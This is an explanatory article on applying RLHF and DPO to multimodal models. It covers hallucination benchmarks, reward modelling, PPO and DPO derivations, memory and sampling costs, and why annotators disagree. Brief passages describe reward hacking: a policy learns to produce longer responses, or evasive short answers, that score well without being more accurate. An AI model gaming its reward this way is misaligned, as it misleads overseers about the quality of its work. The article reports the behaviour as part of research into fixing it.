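# Label ambiguity, sample efficiency and training complexity in RLHF for multimodal models

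## What are RLHF, DPO and hallucination in a model that reads images?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A separate model learns from many such choices to score responses, and the language model then learns to produce responses that score highly. The method spread first through text chatbots. In 2023 researchers applied it to multimodal models, which are language models that also take images as input. In *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) describe their model as the first multimodal model trained with RLHF.

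They hoped to reduce hallucination, meaning statements in a response that the image does not support. In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) had people check the output of leading models. The best, OpenAI's GPT-4V, still had obvious hallucinations in 45.9% of its responses. Models have improved a great deal since, but *DreamRealm* (2026) still describes hallucination as a central obstacle to reliable use. *PLANE* (2026) reports that most mainstream models score badly on its small new benchmark of image descriptions, both for what they invent and for what they leave out.

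### How the model is built and trained

Most multimodal models have three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into a list of vectors, a connector converts those vectors into the form the language model uses for words, and the language model writes the response. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, the best-known simple example. Its encoder, CLIP ViT-L/14, outputs image features $Z_v$. Its connector is a single matrix $W$, which converts these features into vectors $H_v = W \cdot Z_v$ with the same dimension as the language model's word vectors. The language model, Vicuna, receives $H_v$ and the words of the prompt as one sequence and produces the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

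Guo, Lan and colleagues (2026) describe several heavier connectors in *Hallucination in Multimodal Foundation Models*, but the three-part design has lasted. *Do we Really Need Visual Instructions?* (2025) starts from the same three parts, with a newer encoder and language model, and *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) treats LLaVA as the minimal template for the whole family.

Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA in two stages. They first froze the encoder and the language model and trained only $W$, on 595,000 images with captions, so that the image vectors became usable by the language model. Then came supervised fine-tuning, in which they trained $W$ and the language model together on 158,000 sample exchanges about images. Both stages maximize the probability of a reference answer, token by token:

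$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{i} p_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

Here $y$ is the response and, in this and every later formula, $x$ is the image together with the prompt. This objective depends only on how probable the model makes the reference text, not on whether that text is true of the image.

### Why supervised fine-tuning leaves the model prone to hallucination

One weakness is the reference text. GPT-4 wrote LLaVA's 158,000 examples without access to the images. Liu and colleagues gave it captions and the coordinates of boxes around objects, and it used these to write conversations, detailed descriptions and answers to reasoning questions as if it were looking at the image. Sun and colleagues note that the resulting text sometimes does not match the image and that such errors are hard to filter out automatically.

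Better reference text does not eliminate hallucination, because it can contain details that the model cannot make out. Suppose a reference description gives the time on a clock, but the clock face is too blurred to read at the encoder's resolution. The loss still falls when the model gives a definite time, so training favours a confident guess. Sun and colleagues and Yu and colleagues both take this argument from the researcher John Schulman, who made it about text models.

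There is decent evidence for it. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned their model on 1,200 long image descriptions written by GPT-4V, a far stronger model. The number of objects mentioned per response rose about 1.8-fold, and the share of responses with a hallucination rose from 55.5% to 75.3% in their human evaluation. *ReflectCAP* (2026) reports an effect in the same direction with more recent models. Fine-tuning InternVL3.5-4B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 9,647 human-written descriptions substantially lowered factual accuracy. When captions from the paper's own system replaced the human ones, accuracy held and the descriptions covered more. The images were the same in both cases, so only the text differed. Supervised data can also reduce hallucination, as Yu and colleagues found when they fine-tuned on VQAv2, a large set of short questions with human answers.

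Hallucinations can also come from patterns the language model learned from text. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) compared captioning models' errors with the predictions of two simpler models, one given only the image and one given only the preceding words. In one example, a captioning model described a plate of broccoli "and a fork", though the image contained no fork. The word model had also predicted a fork, since forks often follow plates in captions, but the image model had not. Among the systems tested, those that hallucinated more tended to make errors that a text-only model would also make. *HalluScope* (2026) lists language priors and biases in the training data as the commonly accepted causes of hallucination.

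Yu and colleagues also attribute hallucination to the lack of negative examples in supervised fine-tuning. The model sees good answers to imitate but never bad answers marked as bad, so it gets no direct signal about where plausible description ends and invention begins. This is the main argument for using preference data. An experiment by Sun and colleagues is consistent with this explanation. They used a reward model to discard 30%, 50% or 70% of LLaVA's fine-tuning examples and retrained on the rest, but the results on their hallucination benchmark hardly changed. They suggest that the cause could be the missing negative signal or a reward model too weak to identify the bad examples, and the experiment does not show which.

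### Kinds of error, and a kitchen

A hallucination can concern an object (something that is not there), an attribute (the wrong colour or state), a number, a position or an action. In the responses that Yu and colleagues had people correct, objects made up 41.2% of the errors, positions 20.3%, numbers 16.5%, attributes 10.0% and actions 5.3%, and the rest were miscellaneous. These shares describe one model on one set of prompts, and other researchers define the categories differently, so the shares do not compare well across papers. *HalluScope*, for instance, also counts conflicts with the text of the conversation or with general knowledge, while only conflicts with the image count here.

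An invented example makes the later arguments easier to follow. A photograph shows a kitchen with a table, two chairs drawn up to it, a bowl on the table and a wall clock at 11:20. There is no person in it. A model produces two descriptions:

- **Description A:** "A kitchen with a table and two chairs drawn up to it. There is a bowl on the table, and the clock on the wall reads 3:00."
- **Description B:** "A kitchen with a table, two chairs and a bowl. A person is sitting at the table."

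Call each checkable statement a claim. Description A makes eight: the room is a kitchen, it has a table, it has two chairs, the chairs are at the table, there is a bowl, the bowl is on the table, there is a clock on the wall, and the clock reads 3:00. Only the last is wrong. Description B makes five, and the person is wrong. (Someone who split the sentences differently would get slightly different totals.)

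### From a preference pair to a reward

A preference pair is two responses to the same image and prompt, plus a label that marks one as better. The usual notation is $y_w$ for the preferred response and $y_l$ for the other. This ranking label compares only whole responses, so if an annotator picks A over B, it contains no specific information about the clock or the person.

To turn such labels into a score, most RLHF work assumes the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set it out as follows. Each response has a hidden reward $r(x, y)$, and the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends on the difference:

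$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Equal rewards give 50%. A lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. The reward model $r_\phi$ is a network that takes $x$ and $y$ and outputs one number, and training fits it to the labels by minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big)\Big]$$

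Sun and colleagues use the same loss for their multimodal reward model, with the image as an extra input. The loss depends only on differences between the rewards of responses to the same prompt, so adding ten points to all of those rewards doesn't change it. DPO relies on this property.

The next step trains the model that people will actually use, which reinforcement learning calls the policy, $\pi_\theta$. A frozen copy of it from before this stage serves as the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The RLHF objective is expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from that copy:

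$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x, y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The KL divergence in the second term is the average, over responses sampled from the policy, of $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge, and $\beta$ sets the weight of this penalty. A reward model is accurate only on responses like those it was fitted to, so without the penalty the policy will find odd responses that score well but read badly, which is known as reward hacking. The penalty also keeps the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. Practitioners usually maximize the objective with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm.

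### How DPO turns the objective into a loss on pairs

Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches for the same optimum without a separate reward model and without sampling during training. Rafailov and colleagues begin from a known result: for any reward $r$, the policy that maximizes the objective above has the form

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\, r(x, y)\Big)$$

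So the best policy takes the reference model's probabilities and tilts them towards high reward. $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy,

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x),$$

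and the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same $x$. The $Z(x)$ terms cancel. Write $\rho_\theta(y)$ for the ratio $\pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, which rises above 1 when training makes a response more probable than it was. Putting what remains into the reward loss, with the trainable policy in place of $\pi^*$, gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\rho_\theta(y_w)}{\rho_\theta(y_l)}\right)\right]$$

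Suppose the annotator preferred description A in the kitchen pair. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. Suppose training then doubles the probability of A and halves that of B. With $\beta = 0.5$, the value Yu and colleagues use, the quantity inside $\sigma$ becomes $0.5 \log 4 \approx 0.69$. The implied chance that a person prefers A rises from one half to two thirds, and the loss falls to about 0.41. Training has raised the probability of the whole of description A, including its false clock reading.

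*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes DPO as much simpler to implement and more stable to train than RLHF. However, the two methods' equivalence is mathematical and assumes that people's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. The original DPO experiments covered text models of up to 6 billion parameters.

It also matters whether the preference pairs are on-policy, meaning that the model being trained would be likely to produce those responses. Descriptions A and B are on-policy if the model has just generated them. A polished description of the same kitchen by a stronger model probably is not, because the model being trained might give that wording almost no probability. Reinforcement learning samples new responses from the model throughout training, so its data stay on-policy. DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs, which fits the model less well as the model changes.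 Rafailov and colleagues recommend sampling the pairs from the reference model. When the pairs came from a model that is unavailable, they first fine-tune a reference model on the preferred responses to reduce the mismatch.

### How the benchmarks count

**CHAIR**, which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced, compares the objects named in a caption with the objects that annotators recorded for the image, over 80 everyday categories from COCO, a large collection of labelled photographs. It has two forms:

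$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{|\text{false objects}|}{|\text{objects mentioned}|}, \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{|\text{captions with a false object}|}{|\text{captions}|}$$

The original $\text{CHAIR}_s$ scored single-sentence captions. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) applies it to detailed descriptions of up to 512 tokens, where a single hallucinated object makes the whole description count as hallucinated.

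Yu and colleagues' version of **Object HalBench** applies the same idea to 300 COCO images, using eight prompts that ask for detailed descriptions. ChatGPT extracts the objects from each response. The response-level rate is the share of responses with a false object, among those that mention any COCO object, and the mention-level rate is the share of object mentions that are false.

**MHumanEval**, also from Yu and colleagues, has 146 items, 50 from Object HalBench and 96 from MMHal-Bench. People mark the hallucinated words in each response and the type of error, so it covers things the model describes wrongly as well as things that aren't in the image. A changed result on one item moves the overall rate by about 0.7 percentage points.

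**MMHal-Bench** consists of 96 questions in eight categories, which Sun and colleagues chose because a LLaVA model hallucinated when answering them. A text-only GPT-4 compares each answer with a list of objects in the image and a human-written answer, then rates it from 0 to 6, where a score below 3 means a hallucination. Sun and colleagues report 94% agreement between GPT-4 and human judges on the answers of two models. Yu and colleagues found GPT-4 unreliable at spotting hallucinations on this benchmark because the annotations it relies on are incomplete, so they used human judges instead. Published MMHal-Bench results can therefore come from different judges. An uninformative answer with no false claim scores 3, which is higher than the 2 given to a very informative answer with a false claim. Sun and colleagues warn that short or evasive answers can score well.

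**AMBER** (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses 1,004 images in which annotators have listed all visible objects, including those in the background, and does not need a language model as a judge. It scores free descriptions on four measures: CHAIR, the share of responses that mention a false object, the share of mentioned objects that are on a list of objects models are likely to invent, and the share of annotated objects that the response mentions (coverage). Separate yes/no questions test attributes and relations.

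Coverage is the share of the objects in an image that a description mentions. It should be kept separate from any hallucination rate, as the kitchen example shows.

| | Description A | Description B |
|---|---|---|
| False claims | 1 of 8 (12.5%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| Any hallucination? | Yes | Yes |
| False objects among objects mentioned | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Coverage (clock, table, chairs, bowl) | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

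An object counter finds no error in description A, because the image does contain a clock. A response-level human check fails both descriptions equally. A model that wrote only "a kitchen with two chairs" would have a hallucination rate of zero and a coverage of one in four, so the hallucination rate can fall either because a model sees better or because it describes less.

Real models show the same split. In the 2023 tests by Wang and colleagues, Qwen-VL had a false object in fewer of its descriptions than GPT-4V (23.6% against 30.7%), but it also covered fewer of the objects (49.4% against 67.1%), and its average share of false objects was slightly higher (5.5% against 4.6%). *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) reports coverage, under the name recall, next to CHAIR for this reason. Many papers do not report coverage, so a low hallucination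 rate in them may partly reflect descriptions that mention fewer of the objects.

### The three complaints

*RLHF-V* proposes a replacement for ranking labels and for PPO, so its authors had an interest in finding fault with both. Their three complaints are still specific enough to test:

1. **Label ambiguity.** When both responses mix true and false statements about the image, annotators cannot settle which is better, and even a clear choice leaves the right answer unknown.
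2. **Sample efficiency.** One verdict on a whole response gives so little indication of which words earned it that the model needs a large number of labels to learn the intended behaviour.
3. **Training complexity.** Standard RLHF means training several large models and sampling from them extensively, which makes it complicated and expensive.

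## What does standard RLHF take to run on a multimodal model?

The complaint that RLHF training is complex is easiest to test on LLaVA-RLHF, the model Sun and colleagues released in September 2023. They followed the standard recipe of fine-tuning, reward modeling and PPO, and published most of their settings.

### Fine-tuning and 10,000 comparisons

Sun and colleagues first improved the supervised data. They kept 98,000 of the conversations that GPT-4 had written for LLaVA and added 122,000 examples based on human annotations: 83,000 yes/no questions from VQAv2, 16,000 multiple-choice questions from A-OKVQA (which requires outside knowledge) and 23,000 captions from Flickr30k. The resulting model, LLaVA-SFT+, is the baseline for what follows. They held back another 60,000 conversations, 10,000 for human comparisons and 50,000 for reinforcement learning.

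For the comparisons, the fine-tuned model generated two new versions of the last reply in each conversation, with enough randomness that they would differ. The pairs were therefore on-policy at the start of training. Crowdworkers then chose between them. The 10,000 choices cost $3,000, or 30 cents each.

The workers first decided which response had fewer hallucinations. They decided which was more helpful or less incorrect only if they called the first comparison a tie. Each kitchen description has one false claim, so a worker who simply counted errors would call a tie and then probably pick A, which covers more of the room.

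The same reward model was trained on both kinds of judgment, so a response could score high for being truthful or for being helpful. Sun and colleagues considered a separate reward model for honesty but left it for future work. In one of the worked examples for annotators, as printed in the paper, the first response is labeled as having fewer hallucinations, but according to the explanation, only the first response contains one.

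The reward model has the same architecture as LLaVA, except that its last layer converts the final token's vector into a single number. It starts from the fine-tuned model's weights and learns from the 10,000 choices with the Bradley-Terry loss.

### One step of PPO

The last stage needs prompts but no new human judgements. Sun and colleagues used about 72,000 prompts, drawn from the 50,000 held-back conversations, 12,000 multiple-choice questions and 10,000 yes/no questions. They took only the first question of each conversation, because later turns would have put GPT-4's earlier mistakes into the context.

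PPO repeats the same four operations on batch after batch of these prompts.

1. **Sample.** The policy writes a response to each prompt, one token at a time. RL papers call this a rollout.
2. **Score.** The reward model reads the image, the prompt and the finished response and outputs one number. The reference model computes how probable each token would have been before reinforcement learning, which gives the KL penalty.
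3. **Estimate advantages.** A fourth network, the value model, predicts at each token how much reward the rest of the response will bring. The advantage of a token is what the response actually earned from there on, minus this prediction.
4. **Update.** The policy raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of tokens with a negative one, within a limit. The value model moves its predictions towards the rewards that came in.

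The third operation has a general formula with two adjustable constants, which Sun and colleagues both set to 1. With that choice it reduces to a subtraction. Write $\pi_{\text{old}}$ for the policy as it was when it sampled the response, and $k_t = \log \pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ for the drift at token $t$. Then

$$A_t = r_\phi(x, y) \;-\; \beta \sum_{s \ge t} k_s \;-\; V(x, y_{<t})$$

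where $V$ is the value model's prediction and $\beta$, the weight of the KL penalty, was 0.1. They then rescaled the advantages across the whole batch.

The limit in the fourth operation gives PPO the "proximal" in its name. Let $q_t = \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) / \pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ be the change in a token's probability since sampling. For each token, PPO maximizes

$$\min\big(q_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(q_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big)$$

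so a token with a positive advantage brings no further gain once its probability has risen by a factor of $1+\epsilon$. Without this clipping, several updates on one batch could carry the policy far from the model that produced the samples, and the advantages would no longer describe it.

Suppose the policy samples description A of the kitchen, and the reward model fails to detect the wrong clock reading and scores it 2.0. Just before the token "3:00", the value model had predicted 1.2. If the KL term is negligible, the advantage of "3:00" is 2.0 − 1.2 = 0.8. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a common choice, if the token had probability 0.30 at sampling, raising that probability improves the PPO objective in this step only until it reaches 0.36. PPO therefore makes the false time more likely, because the reward model's score was wrong.

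Sun and colleagues ran about 500 PPO steps with a batch size of 512, making four passes through the prompts. This required sampling between 250,000 and 290,000 responses of up to 896 tokens each. DPO on the same 10,000 preference pairs would not have required sampling any responses during training.

### Four networks on one GPU

Sun and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with a 13-billion-parameter reward model. They initialized the value model from the reward model, so it also had 13 billion parameters. At 16-bit precision, each parameter takes two bytes of memory.

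| Network | Parameters | Weights at 16 bits | Does PPO change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 7 billion | 14 GB | Yes |
| Reference model | 7 billion | 14 GB | No |
| Reward model | 13 billion | 26 GB | No |
| Value model | 13 billion | 26 GB | Yes |
| Total | 40 billion | 80 GB | |

The weights of LLaVA-RLHF's models alone would fill the 80 GB of the largest A100, the GPU used to train them, and training needs far more memory. *Rollplex* (Lu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a study of reinforcement learning on video, itemizes the memory for training a 32-billion-parameter model. For each parameter, the weight takes two bytes, and training adds 16 more: four for the gradient, four for a high-precision copy of the weight and eight for the running averages that the Adam optimizer keeps. By the same accounting, full training of LLaVA-RLHF's policy and value models (20 billion parameters together)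 would add 320 GB to the 80 GB of weights.

Sun and colleagues avoided this with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes each large weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, so that the layer computes with $W + BA$. They used adapters of rank 64. For a 4,096 by 4,096 $W$, $B$ and $A$ together have about 524,000 entries, or about 3% of the 16.8 million in $W$. Adapters of that rank on all the attention and feed-forward matrices total roughly 160 million parameters for the 7B language model and 250 million for the 13B one. This reduces the extra 320 GB to less than 7 GB.

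LoRA can also halve the number of weights held in memory. The policy and the reference model differ only in their adapters, so they can share one frozen 7B network, and the reward and value models can likewise share a 13B network. That leaves 20 billion parameters, which take up 40 GB. *Rule-Based Reinforcement Learning for Document Image Classification with Vision Language Models* (2025) reports that its own training needed no extra memory for another model, because it used LoRA and already had the base model at hand. Sun and colleagues say they chose LoRA to fit all four models on one GPU. Their appendix gives the adapter rank and PPO settings but no memory figures. Four separate sets of 16-bit weights would have filled that GPU, so they presumably shared the frozen weights or stored them at lower precision.

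According to the project's code page, LLaVA-RLHF was trained on a single server with eight 80 GB A100s, and it can run on fewer if each GPU takes smaller batches and accumulates gradients over more steps. Standard RLHF does involve several large models, as Yu and colleagues complained, but by the time their complaint appeared, LoRA had already made the memory requirements manageable for a university group.

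### A reward model that misses the same things

The harder problem was the reward model's accuracy. It started as a copy of a fine-tuned multimodal model, and if the policy can't distinguish a clock showing 11:20 from one showing 3:00, a reward model with the same visual ability can't either. In their first experiments, Sun and colleagues found that the reward model sometimes failed to detect hallucinations in the policy's responses.

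PPO then trained the policy to write longer responses, which scored better without being more accurate. Longer image descriptions are more likely to contain an error because each added claim could be false. If each claim had an independent 10% chance of being false, a description with five claims would contain an error 41% of the time, and one with ten claims 65% of the time. A reward model that gives credit for detail but misses many false claims will score the longer description higher.

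Sun and colleagues first tried a stronger reward model, then one with extra information. Their ablation on the 7B policy uses two benchmarks with conflicting incentives, MMHal-Bench and LLaVA-Bench. LLaVA-Bench has 90 instructions about images, and GPT-4 rates each answer against one it wrote itself from a text description, so a score of 100 means parity with GPT-4's answers. They also use MMBench, a multiple-choice test of general ability, to check for side effects.

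| Training of the 7B policy | Reward model | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only (LLaVA-SFT+) | none | 86.3 | 1.8 | 52.1 |
| Plain RLHF | 7B | 87.8 | 1.8 | 50.8 |
| Plain RLHF | 13B | 93.4 | 1.8 | 48.9 |
| RLHF with added facts | 13B | 94.1 | 2.1 | 51.4 |

The larger reward model, which also had a higher-resolution image encoder, raised the LLaVA-Bench score by almost six points but did not change the score on MMHal-Bench, which measures hallucination. Sun and colleagues attribute the unchanged MMHal-Bench score to the longer responses. They also note that automated judges may favour wordy answers, so the longer responses could explain some of the LLaVA-Bench gain too. General ability, measured by MMBench, fell by about three points. Only the version with added facts improved the MMHal-Bench score, and it also recovered most of the loss on MMBench.

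RLHF raised the MMHal-Bench score but left the benchmark's hallucination rate, which Sun and colleagues list in an appendix, almost unchanged. The rate went from 67% after fine-tuning to 68% after full RLHF for the 7B model, and from 55% to 57% for the 13B model. On 96 questions, these are differences of one or two answers. The score rose because the scale also gives points for informativeness, even when an answer contains a hallucination. The large drop in the hallucination rate had come earlier, from the better supervised data, which took the 7B model from 76% to 67% and the 13B model from 84% to 55%.

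Human judges also found hallucinations in fewer of LLaVA-RLHF's answers than the original LLaVA's. Yu and colleagues report rates of 65.6% for LLaVA-RLHF and 70.8% for LLaVA on MMHal-Bench, and 72.6% and 80.8% on their own MHumanEval. But LLaVA-RLHF was also trained on the new supervised data, so this comparison cannot show that the RLHF helped. The evidence suggests that this first run made the model's answers more informative and raised their GPT-4 ratings, but left the hallucination rate about the same.

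### What it took to patch the reward

Sun and colleagues call the added facts and rules Factually Augmented RLHF. They changed the reward model's input and then corrected its score with two simple formulas.

The first change gives the reward model human-written text about the image. For a COCO photograph, this text is its five captions, and for an A-OKVQA question, it is three written explanations of the answer. The reward model receives the text both when it is trained on the 10,000 comparisons and when it scores responses during PPO, but the policy never receives it. If none of the five captions of the kitchen mentions a person, the reward model has evidence against description B even if it processes the image poorly.

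The method works only on images that people have already annotated, which restricts the choice of prompts. Captions also cover only the main contents of a picture. Five people describing a kitchen would probably all leave out the time on the clock, so their captions would not reveal the error in description A. A reward model that relies on captions could also penalize a true detail because no caption mentions it, though the paper doesn't test for this.

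The correctness reward applies to the 22,000 prompts with a known answer. A correct choice adds 2 points and a wrong or irrelevant one adds nothing. The reward is reliable because no network scores the answer, but it covers yes/no and multiple-choice questions, not free-form descriptions.

The length term divides the number of tokens in the response by the maximum of 896 and multiplies the result by a coefficient. Sun and colleagues needed three different coefficients:

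- $-10$ for general questions
- $-40$ for requests for a detailed description
- $+2.5$ for complex reasoning questions, where a longer answer therefore earns slightly more

A separate deduction of 8 points applies to responses that break off before the end.

With these numbers, 100 extra tokens lower a detailed description's score by about 4.5 points. That is a large penalty on the Bradley-Terry scale, where a two-point lead already means an 88% preference. The penalty is strongest on prompts that ask for detail, so it could reduce hallucination by making the model describe less. Sun and colleagues did not measure coverage.

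Someone has to choose all of these values, and they interact. If the length penalty is too weak, the policy pads its answers again, and if it is too strong, the policy drops true details along with false ones. The right balance also depends on the scale of the reward model's scores, which can change whenever someone trains a new reward model. The ablation compares the whole package with plain RLHF, so it does not show whether the captions, the known answers or the length term produced the gain from 1.8 to 2.1, and someone repeating the method on a new model would not know which part to keep. This tuning is a more lasting difficulty than the number of networks, because a bigger GPU does not remove the need for it.

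### Where the time goes now

The complaint is also about sampling, which researchers have since measured in detail, mostly on text. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports that sampling took 91% of total reinforcement learning time for a mathematics model and 84% for a coding model, with responses of up to 16,000 tokens. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier figures of about 70% to over 90%, and reports 49% and 58% from its own measurements on shorter responses.

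Sampling responses can take up most of a training step for a multimodal model, even when the responses are short. *TTRSD* (2026) measured one training step of InternVL3-2B, a small model, on a single image prompt of 919 tokens with a response of 111 tokens. Sampling the response took 13.2 of the 13.6 seconds, or 96.5%. The forward and backward pass that trains the policy took 0.22 seconds.

The reason is that the model generates tokens one after another. In the *TTRSD* timing, each new token took about 119 milliseconds, while scoring a finished text of a thousand tokens, prompt included, took 94 milliseconds in a single pass. These timings are for one sequence on one GPU. Real training generates many responses in parallel, which spreads the time for each pass over the batch, so 96.5% is probably close to a worst case.

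Lu and colleagues tested a setup closer to practice, training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model on four sets of video questions with eight GPUs. Sampling took between 34% and 62% of the time in each step, and most of the rest was spent processing the videos. Prompt tokens made up 79% to 98% of a typical sequence in the video tasks, compared with 11% to 19% in two text-only mathematics sets. The system processed every prompt three times, once to sample the response, once to compute the reference model's probabilities and once to train the policy. A still image produces fewer tokens than a video, so the prompt's share in training on image descriptions probably falls between the text and video figures.

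These video runs used GRPO, which needs no value model, and replaced the reward model with a program that checked the answers. That left only two of the original four networks, the policy and the reference model, but memory was still tight. For the 32-billion-parameter version, Lu and colleagues calculate that keeping everything in memory at once would take about 165 GiB on each GPU, twice what their hardware had. The reference model's weights account for 7.6 GiB of this. Gradients, the high-precision copy of the weights and the optimizer's averages take 60.5 GiB, the intermediate results of the training pass take 28.3 GiB, and the cache for sampling takes 29 GiB. Counting networks, as the original complaint does, is therefore a poor way to estimate memory use when all of the policy's weights are trained.

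### What better software has saved

Some of the time RLHF takes is due to idle hardware, and software can recover it. Sampling uses little of a GPU's arithmetic capacity because most of the time is spent moving weights and cached data. The video prompts are known before the responses exist, so Lu and colleagues process them for the reference model and for training while responses are still being generated. On 32 GPUs, this made each step 1.23 to 1.30 times as fast as running the stages in turn, and the rewards during training closely followed those of the ordinary schedule.

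Idle time also builds up when a few long responses delay an entire batch. In *GLM-5V-Turbo* (2026), a multimodal model for agent tasks, the training system scores each response as soon as it is finished and can end a batch once it has enough responses. *GLM-5V-Turbo* also reports that the usual memory-saving techniques, designed for text, handled images poorly. The system now balances batches by the number of image tokens as well as by length.

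Larger speed-ups have been reported, but they are hard to add up or compare. Gholipour and colleagues examined 80 methods for more efficient sampling in reinforcement learning. Fifty reported only that training ran faster, without showing that the model needed no more samples to reach the same quality, and only 12 measured gains in both speed and sample efficiency. The speed-up of a single system ranged from 1.53 to 20.57 times depending on the configuration. Some of the fastest designs train the policy on responses written by an older version of it, which reduces waiting but makes the data less on-policy. They also warn that speeding up text generation may help little when image processing takes most of the time.

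Sampling still takes more compute than training on fixed data. *Rule-Based Reinforcement Learning for Document Image Classification* found reinforcement learning much less efficient than supervised fine-tuning, because every batch needs a group of new responses that include long reasoning. *InternVL3.5* (2025) compared an offline preference method, which learns from responses collected beforehand, with an online one that samples as it trains. The offline method brought some improvement for a small number of GPU hours, while the online method brought more improvement but used substantially more GPU hours. Running the offline stage before the online stage gave better results than the online method alone, in half the GPU hours.

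## Why do people disagree about which image description is better?

Yu and colleagues write that annotators "usually cannot agree" on an overall ranking when each response has its own strengths and flaws, and that this has hurt the quality of existing RLHF data. They illustrate the point with a pair of responses but give no agreement rate in their argument or experiments. Evidence from other people's data is mixed.

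The kitchen pair shows why annotators might disagree, although it is easier to judge than most real pairs. Yu and colleagues had people correct responses that averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrected segments each, so a pair of them would contain about five errors.

### The same facts, four different rankings

One description of a photograph may give the wrong time on a clock, while another mentions a person who isn't there. Checking every claim against the photograph would reveal both errors, but annotators must still decide which is worse, and they can disagree about that.

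How much one error counts against another depends on how severe each is, and that depends on what the description is for. Most people would probably call the invented person the worse mistake, but someone who wanted to know whether they were late for an appointment would not. An annotator who doesn't know the description's purpose has to assume one.

The number of true claims also matters. A makes seven and B makes four. A third description, C, "A kitchen with two chairs", makes only two claims, both true. Sun and colleagues told their annotators to put fewer hallucinations first, so C beats both A and B. Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) gave nearly the opposite instruction for *Multimodal RewardBench*, a benchmark for testing reward models. They counted overly generic answers as inadequate because of what they leave out, such as "this is a photo of a person" in response to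 a request for a long caption. Two groups of conscientious annotators could therefore label A and C in opposite ways just because their instructions differed.

Suppose each annotator gives a description one point for every true claim and subtracts some number of points for every error. The four annotators below agree on which claims are true and differ only in how many points they subtract per error.

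| Points off for the wrong time | Points off for the invented person | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 2 | A, B, C |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 | A, C, B |
| 6 | 6 | 1 | −2 | 2 | C, A, B |
| 8 | 1 | −1 | 3 | 2 | B, C, A |

Every pair of descriptions comes out both ways somewhere in the table, and none of the disagreement is about the image.

People also disagree because some of them misread the image. If the clock is small, an annotator who doesn't zoom in may accept the 3:00 in description A without checking it, and so find no errors in the description. A larger image, more time or a second annotator will often settle this kind of disagreement, but none of these would reduce the disagreement among the four annotators in the table.

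Ranking two descriptions of an image doesn't show what time a clock in the image reads, even if every annotator agrees on the ranking, and adding more annotators wouldn't help. Yu and colleagues count this as part of annotation ambiguity, but it is a limit on what a ranking can express.

### Taste and fact

For matters of taste, disagreement is useful information. Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *TASTE*, had ten professional designers, in two groups of five, rank graphic designs from four image generators on nine criteria. To get a sense of scale, they compared the designers' agreement with existing data on other preferences. It fell between people's agreement about food and their agreement about films, and below their agreement about the quality of photograph-like images. It also varied by criterion. Typography and spatial accuracy produced about twice as strong a signal as colour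 harmony. That fits the difference between taste and fact, at least for spatial accuracy, because a designer can check a layout against the written brief. (Typography is a mixture. One group judged the choice and spacing of fonts, and the other judged whether the requested text was there and correctly spelled.)

Zhu and colleagues also point out that the same low level of agreement can have different causes. The raters may be answering at random, they may share a weak preference with a lot of individual noise, or they may belong to groups with consistent but incompatible tastes. A single reward model handles the last case badly. If half the annotators always prefer the fuller description and half always prefer the safer one, each description wins 50% of the time, and the Bradley-Terry model assigns them equal rewards even though every annotator had a consistent preference.

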